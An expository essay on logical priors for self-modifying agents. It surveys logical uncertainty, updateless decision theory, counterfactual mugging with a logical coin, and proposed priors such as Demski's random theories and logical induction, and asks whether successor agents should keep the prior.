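# Logical Priors in Self-Modifying Agents: Which to Choose, and Whether Successors Should Keep It

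## What does it mean to have a prior over mathematical facts?

A logical prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to mathematical statements and the results of computations before working them out. The idea belongs to decision theory and to agent foundations, a younger field that studies reasoning and choice in agents that are part of the world they act on. Most people use something like a logical prior without having a name for it. It becomes disputed once an agent can rewrite its own program or build its replacement, because the agent must then decide whether the later version, which will have computed more, should still act on the earlier probabilities.

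The millionth decimal digit of pi is either even or odd, and nothing that happens in the world could change which. Its parity is a *logical fact*, a truth that proof or computation alone can settle. A computer can find the digit in seconds, but someone who has to bet on its parity without one can sensibly accept even odds on either side. The bettor's doubt is *logical uncertainty*, which comes from limited computation, whereas doubt about tomorrow's weather comes mostly from limited observation. The 50% probability the bettor assigns to each parity is a small part of their logical prior.

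Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, considers the digit of pi at position 10^100, which nobody has the resources to compute. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit is fixed and mathematicians have not proved that the digits of pi are evenly spread. Number theory has subtler cases. Before anyone has tested a large number N for divisors, a reasonable probability that it is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number.

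Such probabilities can respond to evidence in the usual way. The computer engineer Wei Dai put a puzzle to a mailing list in which twenty people exist. Ten of them hold the numbers 0 to 9, one each, and the other ten all hold the digit of pi at position 100! (100 factorial). You see only your own number and must guess the digit. If the digit matches your number, eleven of the twenty people hold that number; if it does not, only one does. Starting from 1/10 for each digit, Bayes' rule gives 11/20 to your own number and 1/20 to each of the others. Ross F., replying in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, gave the same answer of 55 per cent. Dai's harder question was which principles of reasoning could justify this answer, given that standard probability theory does not allow the initial 1/10.

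### Logical omniscience

The obstacle is the axioms of probability. Yuan's version has three: a trivially true statement gets probability 1, logically equivalent statements get the same probability, and the probability of A equals the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B". Suppose the millionth digit of pi is odd. Then "the millionth digit is odd" is a theorem, and given the axioms of arithmetic, every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth, so its probability has to be 1. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*. A reasoner who meets it can still be unsure of statements that the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor refute, but those axioms determine every digit of pi.

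No program can meet the requirement in full. If one did, its probabilities would be near 1 for the provable statements of arithmetic and near 0 for the refutable ones, so rough estimates would be enough to tell them apart. No program can do that correctly for every such statement. Even a computation that is certain to finish, such as finding a digit of pi, takes time. The statistician Leonard Savage noted the odd consequence that someone who must bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it first to comply with the theory, even when the computation costs more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking observed that Savage's puzzle is entirely general.

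Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give a sharper case. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. Obviously he may rationally look at it, but on the standard theory he is already certain of the answer, so the note is worth nothing to him and even the tiny effort of looking makes it irrational to do so.

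A natural repair would be to ask for less, and to require only that an agent respect the *obvious* logical steps. Elga and Rayo show in two lines why this fails. To respect the step from A to B is to give B at least as much probability as A. If A₁ obviously entails A₂, which obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ, then respecting each step gives

P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ),

and so the agent has also respected the leap from A₁ to Aₙ, which may be as long and unobvious as any proof in mathematics. So a single set of probabilities cannot be faultless on the easy steps and ignorant about the hard ones.

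There are several ways around this. Elga and Rayo themselves let one agent hold several sets of probabilities, each for use under different conditions. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, builds on Hacking to develop a version of Bayesianism that allows ignorance of logical facts and includes an account of how to learn them. The best-known proposal from agent foundations is logical inductors, which are algorithms whose probabilities improve as more proofs become available.

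Faster hardware would let an agent settle more logical facts, but it would still have to act before settling others. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a video-game player who can hold every possible game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game will do when he presses a given button. An agent that is part of its own environment cannot be in his position, because it is smaller than that environment.

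### Policies

The usual way to make a decision is to learn what you can, update your probabilities, and take the action with the highest expected value. An agent can instead choose a *policy*, a rule that specifies what it does for each thing it might observe or compute. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls this policy selection. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected value under its prior, then does what that policy prescribes for its situation. Decision theorists call such an agent *updateless* because what it learns later doesn't change which policy it follows.

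Dai set out the first version of the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a compact statement of a later one. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E of the world, U(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f. Call the best mapping f\*. When the input X arrives, the agent returns f\*(X), and it never has to calculate an expected value again.

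Logical uncertainty enters through the function M. To specify M, the agent has to judge what various programs would output, and Dai said explicitly that the agent is not logically omniscient. He assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply the probabilities, and called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem. So updateless decision theory relied on a logical prior from the start, but Dai did not say how to construct it.

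The two recipes usually agree. In Dai's example, an agent must predict each draw from an urn with five red and five white balls. The policy that scores best over all possible orders of drawing is to state the share of red balls among those left, which is also what a Bayesian who updates would say. Soares and Fallenstein add that policy selection can never do worse than updating, since "act as if you had updated" is itself one of the available policies. Their claim holds when policies are scored using the prior. Someone who thinks an agent should judge its options by what it now knows will reject that way of scoring, and the disagreement shows in problems where the two recipes recommend different actions.

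### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*, from Vladimir Nesov's 2009 post of the same name on the forum LessWrong. Omega, an imaginary predictor that never lies or errs, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 after tails. You know nothing about the game until Omega appears, explains all this, tells you that the coin landed tails, and asks for the money.

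Before the toss there are two policies worth comparing. An agent whose policy is to refuse gets nothing either way. The policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

An updateless agent therefore pays, even though it has seen how the coin landed. According to the 2010 LessWrong post *Another attempt to explain UDT*, learning which branch you are in does not affect anything, because both branches keep their original weight.

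Instead, an agent that updates on seeing tails assigns heads a probability of 0, so it no longer counts the $10,000. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so the agent refuses. Each step is correct by the ordinary standards of expected value, but before the toss the same agent would have wanted to be one that pays. Nesov notes that with advance warning, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it ever refused to pay Omega. After tails, it would then hand over the $100 because that is the smaller loss. A reader of his post suggested imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega explained that it would have given you $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that you would refuse to pay after tails. You would then wish you were the kind of agent that pays.

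The case for paying does not depend on these exact numbers. At these stakes, the paying policy has the higher expected value whenever the prior probability of heads is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Omega need not be perfect either. If it predicts correctly with probability r whichever policy you have, paying is better for any r above 0.505. Demski and Garrabrant give a card game without a predictor that they describe as equivalent. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she is tempted to show it, because she then loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever it is, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses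 25 cents every game.

Whether paying Omega is the best policy depends on the prior, so the advice to follow the policy your prior rates best is only as good as that prior. A reader of Nesov's post proposed another predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and refusing is worth $10,000 × q, so refusing is better once q exceeds about one third. It would be perverse to give No-mega that much weight in Nesov's problem, where Omega is there by stipulation.

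Some philosophers reject the advice altogether. Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that faring better does not show that a choice was rational, because a predictor can reward people for being irrational. An older dispute concerns agents who do badly only because they cannot bind themselves in advance. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) held that this does not count against the agents' decision rule. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that we should reject that defence.

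Much of this dispute matters less in practice for an agent that can edit its own program, because it can commit itself in advance. It may hold that refusing is rational once the coin has landed and still see, before the toss, that a version of itself that pays is worth $4,950 more than one that refuses.

### Successors and reflective stability

A *successor* is the agent that results when an agent rewrites itself or builds a replacement. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the initial agent has all the power, since it decides exactly what the successor will be, but the successor may be far more intelligent and will know things its maker did not. An agent is *reflectively stable* if it has no incentive to replace its own way of deciding with another.

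Agents that update before they choose often fail this test. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that follows causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, in which an agent weighs only what its action will cause. Someone is about to copy this agent and make it play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Two players who cooperate get 2 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Once the copy exists, each player reasons that its move cannot affect the other's, so both defect and get 1. If the agent rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, the copy inherits the change and each gets 2. The agent therefore has reason, by the standards of causal decision theory, to stop following that theory. An agent that updates and foresees a counterfactual mugging has the same incentive to rewrite itself. According to the LessWrong wiki's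 entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, this matters in practice because an advanced AI will have to analyse its own behaviour and that of the next generation it may build, and because an incentive to self-modify is itself risky.

An updateless agent has no incentive to precommit in counterfactual mugging, because it already does what it would have committed to do. But an agent with a bad prior can also be stable. It ranks possible successors by the same prior it uses to rank policies, so it may well approve of a successor that keeps that prior.

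With an ordinary coin this seems tolerable, because the agent only has to act as though it had not looked. A logical fact is harder to handle. If Omega had used the parity of the millionth digit of pi as its coin, an agent that kept following its prior would be paying for the sake of a world it can prove impossible. The agent also has to get that prior from somewhere, although the standard axioms allow only the true answer about the digit. Which logical prior should an agent start with? Should its successors keep that prior after they have worked out the facts it was unsure of? And who should decide, the agent itself when it first rewrites its program, or an overseer, meaning the person or group whose judgement it is built to follow?

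## Which priors over logical facts have been proposed, and how could one be chosen?

Most proposals begin with the standard axioms of probability, even though those axioms allow only the true answer about a digit of pi. In these proposals, the axioms describe the ideal that an agent would reach with unlimited time, and the remaining problem is what a program can do before then. An assignment P of probabilities to sentences is *coherent* if it obeys the three axioms from the previous section.

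Yuan describes coherent assignments with a theorem he believes is due to the logician Haim Gaifman. Suppose P gives probability 1 to everything in a theory T, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. Then P is coherent exactly when there is a probability measure on the models of T such that P(A) is the probability that A is true in a model drawn at random from that measure. A model is a mathematical structure in which the axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model of arithmetic, and others contain extra, "non-standard" numbers. Whatever the axioms settle, including every digit of pi, is the same in all the models. Statements the axioms leave undecided, such as the statement that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, are true in some models and false in others. So choosing a coherent prior means choosing weights for the models, and the theorem allows any weights.

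The previous section noted that no program can compute such a P. One proof, which is used again below, starts by supposing that some program does. A second program, D, can then use the first to look up the probability of "D outputs 1". (A standard trick lets a program refer to its own code.) If the answer is above one half, D outputs 0. Otherwise it outputs 1. D always halts, so arithmetic can prove what it outputs. In the first case arithmetic refutes "D outputs 1", so a coherent P would have given it probability 0. In the second case arithmetic proves it, so P would have given it probability 1. Either way, the computed probability is wrong by at least one half.

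A weaker goal is for a program to keep revising its estimates so that each one converges to the coherent value, even if the program can never determine how close an estimate is. Several of the proposals below are designed to achieve this.

### Random theories

Universal priors for predicting strings of bits fail as priors over logical facts when they are applied by numbering all sentences and writing 1 for true and 0 for false. Demski's 2012 conference paper, *Logical Prior Probability*, explains that a universal prior does not take into account that the bits stand for sentences, so even after learning that A is true it leaves some probability on the negation of A. Conditioning it on more and more axioms does not fix this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that the probability it gives to ever longer lists of the axioms of arithmetic must shrink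 to zero, so the conditional probabilities may be poorly behaved.

Demski's alternative is to build a theory at random, one sentence at a time. A simple grammar generates random sentences, choosing each symbol with some fixed probability, so short sentences come up more often than long ones. The process adds each sentence to the theory unless it contradicts itself or the sentences already there, in which case the process discards it and draws another. The process never stops, but for any particular sentence A, either A or its negation goes in after finitely many steps. The prior probability of A is the chance that A goes in rather than its negation.

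Demski proves that these probabilities are consistent with logic. A provable sentence can never contradict a consistent theory, so with probability 1 it is eventually added to the theory. Once A has been added, nothing can rule out a consequence of A, so the consequence is at least as probable as A. Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano came up with a similar construction.

The consistency check can't always be completed, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation builds many random theories and searches each for contradictions for a limited time t, removing a sentence whenever it finds a contradiction. It records whether A or its negation came up, then raises t and starts again. A long enough search finds any given contradiction, so the share of runs that end with A converges to the right value.

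Early estimates can be silly, however. Before the search has found any contradictions, the probability of A depends on how often the grammar produces A and how often it produces "not A". If the grammar adds a negation sign with probability 1/8, then "not A" comes up an eighth as often as A, and A starts with a probability of about 8/9, whatever sentence A is. So "the millionth digit of pi is 7" and "the millionth digit of pi is 8" both start at about 8/9. The approximation corrects this with enough time, but an agent that needs a logical prior is by definition short of time.

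### Learning from examples, and its limit

Mathematicians gain confidence in a general claim by checking cases. Gaifman's condition makes this a requirement: as the confirmed cases approach all the cases, the probability of "every number has property F" should approach 1. In "Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic" (2012), Marcus Hutter and co-authors wanted a prior that satisfies this condition and also gives some probability to every sentence that could be true. They use models that, roughly, contain no unnamed objects that could break a generalisation which holds in every named case. Roughly, they list the sentences that have such a model, choose one for each sentence, and mix the chosen models with positive weights that sum to 1. Each sentence on the list then has at least the weight of its own model.

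A very attractive prior would be coherent and satisfy Gaifman's condition for all general claims about the whole numbers, however complicated. Nobody can use such a prior, even approximately. If every number has some property that a computation can check, then every instance is provable and has probability 1, so the condition gives the general claim probability 1 too. The same step works for claims built out of those claims, and so on. The prior therefore gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. A formula of arithmetic can define anything that a program converges to, but Alfred Tarski showed that no such formula can define arithmetical truth, so no program can converge to this prior.

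Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that the conflict persists under much weaker assumptions. As Garrabrant and colleagues report it, no program can approximate beliefs that satisfy Gaifman's condition, avoid unwarranted certainty, and are coherent even in a very weak sense. Most later work drops Gaifman's condition. I think this is the right choice, since the alternative is a prior that no agent could consult.

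### The worst-case score

Scott Garrabrant proposed picking the weights on models by imagining an adversary. Give every sentence φ a fixed positive weight μ(φ), with the weights adding up to 1. If M turns out to be the true model, the assignment P scores

Σ μ(φ) · log₂ P(φ) over the sentences true in M, plus Σ μ(φ) · log₂(1 − P(φ)) over the sentences false in M.

A perfect score is 0, and assigning probability one half to every sentence scores −1 in every model. Garrabrant's prior is the probability assignment with the highest worst-case score over all models of the theory.

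He proved that exactly one assignment achieves this and that it is coherent. If an assignment broke one of the axioms, a small adjustment to the offending probabilities would raise its score by the same amount in every model, including the one where it scores worst, so it could not be the best. The argument also gives a measure of incoherence, which is the largest improvement that a change would guarantee in every model. This could help in judging the incoherent probabilities that real programs have to use. Garrabrant nonetheless rated this prior below Demski's.

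The weights matter a great deal, even though the rule looks free of arbitrary choices. Suppose nearly all the weight falls equally on A, B, and "A and B", where A and B are undecided and unrelated sentences. Giving each a probability of about one half is then close to the best you can do. But if "A and B" is as likely as A, this prior makes A and B almost equivalent, only because "A but not B" had little weight.

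### The selective teller of theorems

All these coherent priors already give probability 1 to the true parity of the millionth digit of pi, so an agent that wants to treat the digit as a coin flip can't use them. A natural alternative is to start from a computable prior that respects only the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and to update it by Bayes' rule whenever somebody proves a theorem. Demski found that anyone who controls the order in which the agent learns the theorems can then push its probabilities up and down at will, even though every theorem is true.

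Let A be a statement that the axioms leave undecided, and suppose the teller wants to lower its probability. The teller needs a theorem B to which the agent, given A and everything it has heard so far, assigns at most one half. The program D from the earlier argument supplies one, if it looks up these conditional probabilities instead of P. If D finds a value of at most one half for "D outputs 1", it outputs 1, and "D outputs 1" is the theorem. If it finds more than one half, "D does not output 1" is the theorem. Since B is provable, so is "A implies B", and the teller announces that. The update removes the cases where A is true and B false, so

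new odds on A = old odds on A × P(B | A),

which is at most half of what they were. Seven announcements take A from 50% to below 1%. Announcing theorems of the form "not A implies B" at least doubles the odds each time, so the teller can bring A back up, and then down again, for ever.

A self-modifying agent has reason to care about this even if nobody is trying to deceive it, because it chooses which theorems to look for. Another agent that wants to influence it can also choose which proofs to show it.

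Under Demski and Sam Eisenstat's "untrollable" prior, the agent assumes that the sentences it hears are drawn at random from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence a nonzero probability. The sampling process skips any sentence that contradicts earlier draws by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone, which a program can check. The probability of A is the chance that A is eventually drawn. When the agent hears a theorem X, it updates on "the next draw was X", not merely on "X is true".

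A's probability therefore cannot fall below μ(A) as long as nothing the agent has heard contradicts A, because A has at least that chance of being the next draw. The same argument applied to A's negation gives an upper bound. The probabilities also converge as the agent hears more theorems. If all future random draws are fixed in advance, each new theorem may rule out some of them, but whether A is accepted depends on only finitely many draws, and after some point these stop changing. If the teller eventually announces every theorem, the agent's probabilities converge to Demski's prior with the axioms built in.

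Although this prior provides that protection, an agent that uses it learns poorly. Suppose the agent hears that a slow program output 0 on each of its first million inputs. It treats these reports as independent draws, so they rule out sentences that contradict them but barely affect its prediction for the next input. A mathematician would strongly suspect that the next output is also 0.

### Logical induction

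Garrabrant and colleagues get much better learning by giving up Bayes' rule for updating on new theorems. Their probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents is a probability of 30%.

The market opens once a day. By day n, a *deductive process* has produced a finite list of theorems, for instance all those with a proof in arithmetic of at most n characters. A *trader* is a program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell at the posted prices, and its running time must be at most polynomial in n. Its orders may depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

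That last rule deals with self-reference. Consider the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". If it costs less than 50 cents, it is true and everyone should buy. Otherwise it is false and everyone should sell. If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the market. A trader whose orders change continuously with the price must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

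A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. More exactly, each day n gives one value of the trader's holdings for every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems listed by that day. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values, across all days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. For example, if the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day. It risks a finite sum until the proof appears, and after that it makes 50 cents a day.

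A logical inductor is a market that no trader using a fast program can exploit for more than a limited amount. This is a weaker version of the Dutch book test, an old test of rationality that you fail if a bookmaker can offer you bets that are sure to lose you money. The full test is too strict here, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that you don't can sell you a losing bet. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of logical induction, calls the result a partial solution.

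The proof that logical inductors exist constructs one. One part of the algorithm combines more and more traders into a single giant trader, and another keeps each of them within a budget. On day n, a third part, the market maker, searches for prices at which the giant trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the giant trader's trades vary continuously with prices. Its gains over all time therefore total at most a dollar, so it can't exploit the market, and neither can any trader inside it.

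### What the market guarantees

Every price converges, because if the price of φ kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. This holds for any computable order of proofs, so a selective teller of that kind cannot make an inductor's prices swing forever, although it may make them swing for a long time. The limiting prices are coherent, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for everything the axioms refute.

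Demski's approximation also becomes coherent in the limit, but an inductor differs in recognising patterns well before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run as its input grows, and there is no general proof that its output is always one of these. For each input n, the claim "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down and very slow to verify. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability an inductor assigns to the nth claim on day n tends to 1, however slow the verification. The probabilities of the three separate outputs also come to add up to 1, even while the inductor cannot yet predict which is correct.

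When traders can find no pattern to exploit, prices converge to frequencies. If no trader can predict far-off digits of pi, for example, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents when the digits are taken in sequence. An agent needs this sort of answer for a logical coin, and the coherent priors could not give it. An inductor also learns to trust its later prices. Its probability for φ, conditional on its later probability for φ being above 95%, is eventually at least about 95%.

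Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted in a reasoner about mathematics, and claim that their algorithm has the first 12. They built in only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and derived the others. The five that are missing or doubtful include Gaifman's condition and efficiency. The algorithm is far too slow to run on anything interesting, and its guarantees cover only what happens eventually, with no useful bound on how long that takes.

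### What the criterion leaves open

This last point is a serious problem for an agent that must fix its prior on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if you change its prices arbitrarily on finitely many days. You could set every price to zero on day 23, or replace the first billion days of prices with nonsense. So two logical inductors can disagree completely on any day you name, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer either.

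Time removes the disagreement about anything the axioms settle, but not about the rest. For an undecidable sentence φ, the theorems guarantee only that the limiting price lies between

C · 2^(−κ(φ)) and 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)),

where κ(φ) is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is some positive constant that depends on the inductor. The consistency of arithmetic is such a sentence. An inductor learns to expect no contradiction among proofs of any length you care to specify, yet its limiting price for "there is no contradiction at all" need not even be high.

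Two inductors for the same axioms can disagree permanently. Suppose the language includes a symbol b that appears in none of the axioms, and one inductor settles on 70% for b. Swapping b and "not b" everywhere, in the prices and in the theorems, produces another inductor for the same axioms, because the criterion does not distinguish b from "not b". The new inductor settles on 30% for b.

Much of this freedom in the algorithm comes from choosing the order in which traders join and their starting budgets. Traders that join early with large budgets have a lot of influence on early prices. Ordering traders by the simplicity of their programs seems natural, but simplicity depends on the programming language.

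Christiano has also raised a worry about traders that predict badly on purpose. A trader is a program, and it need not be designed to make money. Some programs will trade well for a long time, accumulate wealth, and then spend it on moving one price just as the inductor's user is about to act on it. In counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, traders that can hold the price of heads below 1/101, the threshold for paying, when the agent fixes its prior can change what the agent does from then on.

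The danger is limited because a trader can lose only what it has, and because other traders profit by betting against a distorted price. But the second safeguard works only if the bet eventually pays out, so it is weak for undecidable statements and for statements about what would have happened if the user had acted differently. The criterion itself doesn't help either, since it allows a burst of bad prices on finitely many days.

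### Estimates from arguments

Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu take another approach, which they call the presumption of independence. They want a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of informal arguments about it and returns a best estimate. The procedure treats two things as independent unless an argument connects them, and revises its estimate when someone supplies such an argument.

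The usual reasoning about twin primes is a good illustration. By the earlier estimate, a hundred-digit number N has a 1 in 230 chance of being prime. If the primality of N and of N + 2 were independent, both would be prime about once in 52,900 cases. But N and N + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to 1 in 26,450. If their divisibility by 3 were independent, neither would be divisible by 3 in 4/9 of cases. The true fraction is 1/3, so the estimate falls by a quarter to about 1 in 35,300. Anyone can check the argument for each correction, but none of these arguments proves whether N and N + 2 are both prime for any particular N.

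This approach is closer to what number theorists do than a market of programs is. It assigns even odds to a logical coin, such as the parity of a remote digit of pi, until someone finds an argument to the contrary. But the procedure is hard to state in general. In 2024 follow-up work, Christiano, Neyman, Xu and two co-authors proposed that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, so its estimate of the difference between a quantity and its estimate of that quantity should be zero. They found obstacles even in particular estimation problems, and left the search for a satisfactory estimator open.

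### Grounds for choosing

Coherence does little to narrow the choice of prior, because every probability measure on models satisfies it, and no agent can achieve it at any finite time. Being able to approximate a prior is also a weak reason to choose it. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a program can get every theorem right in the limit by giving each sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof, but such a program would refuse even a generous bet on a digit of pi it had not yet computed.

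Simplicity is a more informative criterion, but the resulting prior depends on the grammar, the weights or the programming language. People usually excuse this because the choice changes probabilities by at most a constant factor, which evidence will eventually outweigh. That defense is much weaker for an updateless agent, because later evidence does not remove the factor from the prior it acts on. At the stakes of counterfactual mugging, reducing the probability of the rewarded outcome from one half by a factor of about 50 is enough to make the agent refuse to pay.

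Resistance to manipulation is harder to give up, because the agent may have to deal with people and programs that would exploit a weak prior. So far, greater resistance has come with weaker learning. The untrollable prior firmly limits how far a teller can shift its probabilities, but it hardly generalises. Logical inductors generalise very well but may contain strategic traders.

The remaining option is human judgement. Demski and Garrabrant observe that updating a Bayesian prior on whatever gets proved matches mathematical intuition poorly unless one restricts the domain and designs the prior carefully. They add that mathematicians seem to reason about uncertain mathematics without special difficulty. In the discussion below Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield gives the example of the Poincaré conjecture. Experts had no settled view on it until William Thurston, working on three-dimensional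 spaces, placed it inside a broader conjecture and found evidence for other parts of that one. A consensus then formed that both were true. Corfield argues that a theory of mathematical belief should allow for such analogies. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that an inductor will learn any analogy that a fast program can turn into predictions about sentences. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies take that form.

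Human judgement may be the best available check on a formal prior, but people disagree, and they have judgements about few logical sentences. An agent could defer to its overseer's prior. This would settle whose judgement counts, but not how to extend it to sentences the overseer has never considered. A designer could also require the prior to be thin, meaning that computing it more precisely does not bring in new logical facts.

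On present evidence, a logical inductor with its traders ordered by simplicity looks like the strongest general candidate, mainly because it can give sensible odds on facts that are settled but not yet computed. An agent that uses one must still choose the day on which to read its prices, and the logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about the prices on any single day.

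## Why would an agent build a successor that keeps its logical prior?

An agent with a logical prior can bet on facts it has not worked out. A successor with more computing power will work out many of them, and in most situations its maker would want it to use the answers. Vladimir Nesov's 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* describes an exception, in which Omega's coin is replaced with a *logical coin*, a logical fact that serves as a coin toss for anyone who has not computed it.

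In this version, Omega computes a distant digit of pi and treats even as tails and odd as heads. The rest of the game stays the same. Omega appears, explains the rules, tells you the digit is 8, and asks for the $100. You can check the digit yourself.

The case for paying feels much weaker than with an ordinary coin, because an even digit of pi could never have been odd. The 2012 LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* says that to an agent with the proof, Omega's request looks like a demand for payment because 2 + 2 = 4. The post still argues that an agent should build successors that pay.

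### A successor with one bit to fill in

The argument first appeared as a numbered list in the comments on Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. Its first premise is that a good decision theory always does what it would have precommitted to doing. The next step is to treat precommitment as a case of writing a successor, because an agent that binds itself to a later action is in effect writing the program that will act.

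Suppose the agent must write a program P that will face Omega, which uses the parity of the millionth digit of pi as its coin. The agent receives P's winnings and bears its losses. The agent can't compute the digit before P has to be ready, but P will have enough computing power to do so.

However elaborate P is, the money depends only on whether P pays if Omega asks, so the agent has a single yes-or-no choice to make. Nesov objected that P could instead compute the digit first and then act on the result. But Omega asks only when the digit is even, so P can already infer the parity from the request, and a rule to compute the digit and refuse if it is even has the same effect as a rule to refuse.

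If the agent fills in "refuse", it gets nothing either way. If it fills in "pay", it wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so choosing "pay" amounts to betting on the digit. As in the ordinary mugging, the bet has an expected value of $4,950 if odd and even are equally likely, and it is worth taking whenever p, the agent's probability for odd, is above 1/101. An agent that bets on digits of pi at all will take this bet, which means writing a P that pays. If the digit turns out to be even, P will hand over the $100 even though it can prove that the digit is even.

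P does not need any false beliefs to do this. It can state that the digit is even, show the proof, and still pay. It keeps its maker's way of ranking policies, but it can know far more than its maker did.

The maker still generally wants P to use its computations. Suppose someone offers P an even-money bet of $100 on the same digit and lets it pick the side. P is sure to win $100 if it computes the digit first but wins nothing on average if it guesses, so the maker wants P to compute, even though the maker cannot yet tell which side will win. Omega's offer is different because the payment in the odd case depends on what P would do in the even case. Without such a link, the best policy by the maker's probabilities is also the best choice in each case taken separately, so the maker and its successor agree on what to do.

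### From one bit to a whole prior

To handle a single mugging, an agent needs only one instruction, such as "if Omega asks about the millionth digit, pay". *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* draws a much larger conclusion, that the agent seems to need an unchanging logical prior and to need to follow it forever. That conclusion requires an extra step, which the post leaves mostly implicit.

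Suppose the agent expects muggings over many different logical facts, at stakes it cannot list in advance. If Omega offers a reward R against a payment C, the agent wants its successor P to pay exactly when pR > (1 − p)C, where p is the probability the agent would have given the fact before anyone worked it out. P therefore needs the value of p for whichever fact Omega picks. A stored prior supplies this for every case, while a list of instructions covers only the muggings the agent foresaw. This gives the agent a reason to want a successor that behaves as if it had the prior, at least in problems where the reward in one case depends on what the successor does in another. It doesn't strictly require the agent to pass on the prior itself.

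The relevant p also has to allow for how Omega picked the digit. A reader of Nesov's 2009 post pointed out that an Omega that knows the digits beforehand could choose an even one every time and collect $100 from every agent that pays. Nesov replied that, in his problem, Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. A maker without that assurance has to put a number on its suspicion. If it gives probability q to an Omega that picks only even digits, and otherwise expects a fair one, paying is worth

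4,950(1 − q) − 100q,

which stays positive until q reaches about 98%.

### Two versions with different aims

In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen gives another explanation of why the two versions disagree. He calls the weights an agent puts on possible worlds its "caring measure", because they determine how much the agent will give up in one world to gain something in another. Before it computes the digit, the agent gives half its weight to each parity and will trade $100 in the even world for $10,000 in the odd one. Once it has computed that the digit is even, it gives the odd world no weight and won't give up any money for a prize there.

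The agent's goals are the same as before in the usual sense, since it values money just as much. But it chooses based on value multiplied by weight, and that product has changed. The earlier version values paying at +$4,950, while the later version values it at −$100. To the earlier version, the later one is an agent with different aims running on the same machine, so the earlier version has the usual reason to rewrite it if it can.

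Benson-Tilsen doubts that an agent's goals can be kept fixed by having it care only about the real world and learn which world that is, because he doubts that caring and learning can be separated so cleanly. An agent's observations always fit many possible worlds and don't determine how much weight to give each one. For ordinary facts, an updateless agent fixes the weights once. For logical facts, an agent with limited computing power has to give weight to worlds that are in fact contradictory, then remove that weight as it computes more. He finds this paradoxical, since he would naively think of the caring measure as fixed, yet an agent has to learn logical facts. He wonders whether maximising expected utility is the right picture.

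A commenter on the 2012 post called the idea of caring about mathematical statements a type error, arguing that statements are descriptions and an agent cares about what they describe. If the digit is even, nothing fits the description "the world in which it is odd". This is a fair objection to the phrase "degrees of caring", but it doesn't change the bet. A maker that cares only about real money and doesn't know the digit still calculates that a paying successor is worth $4,950.

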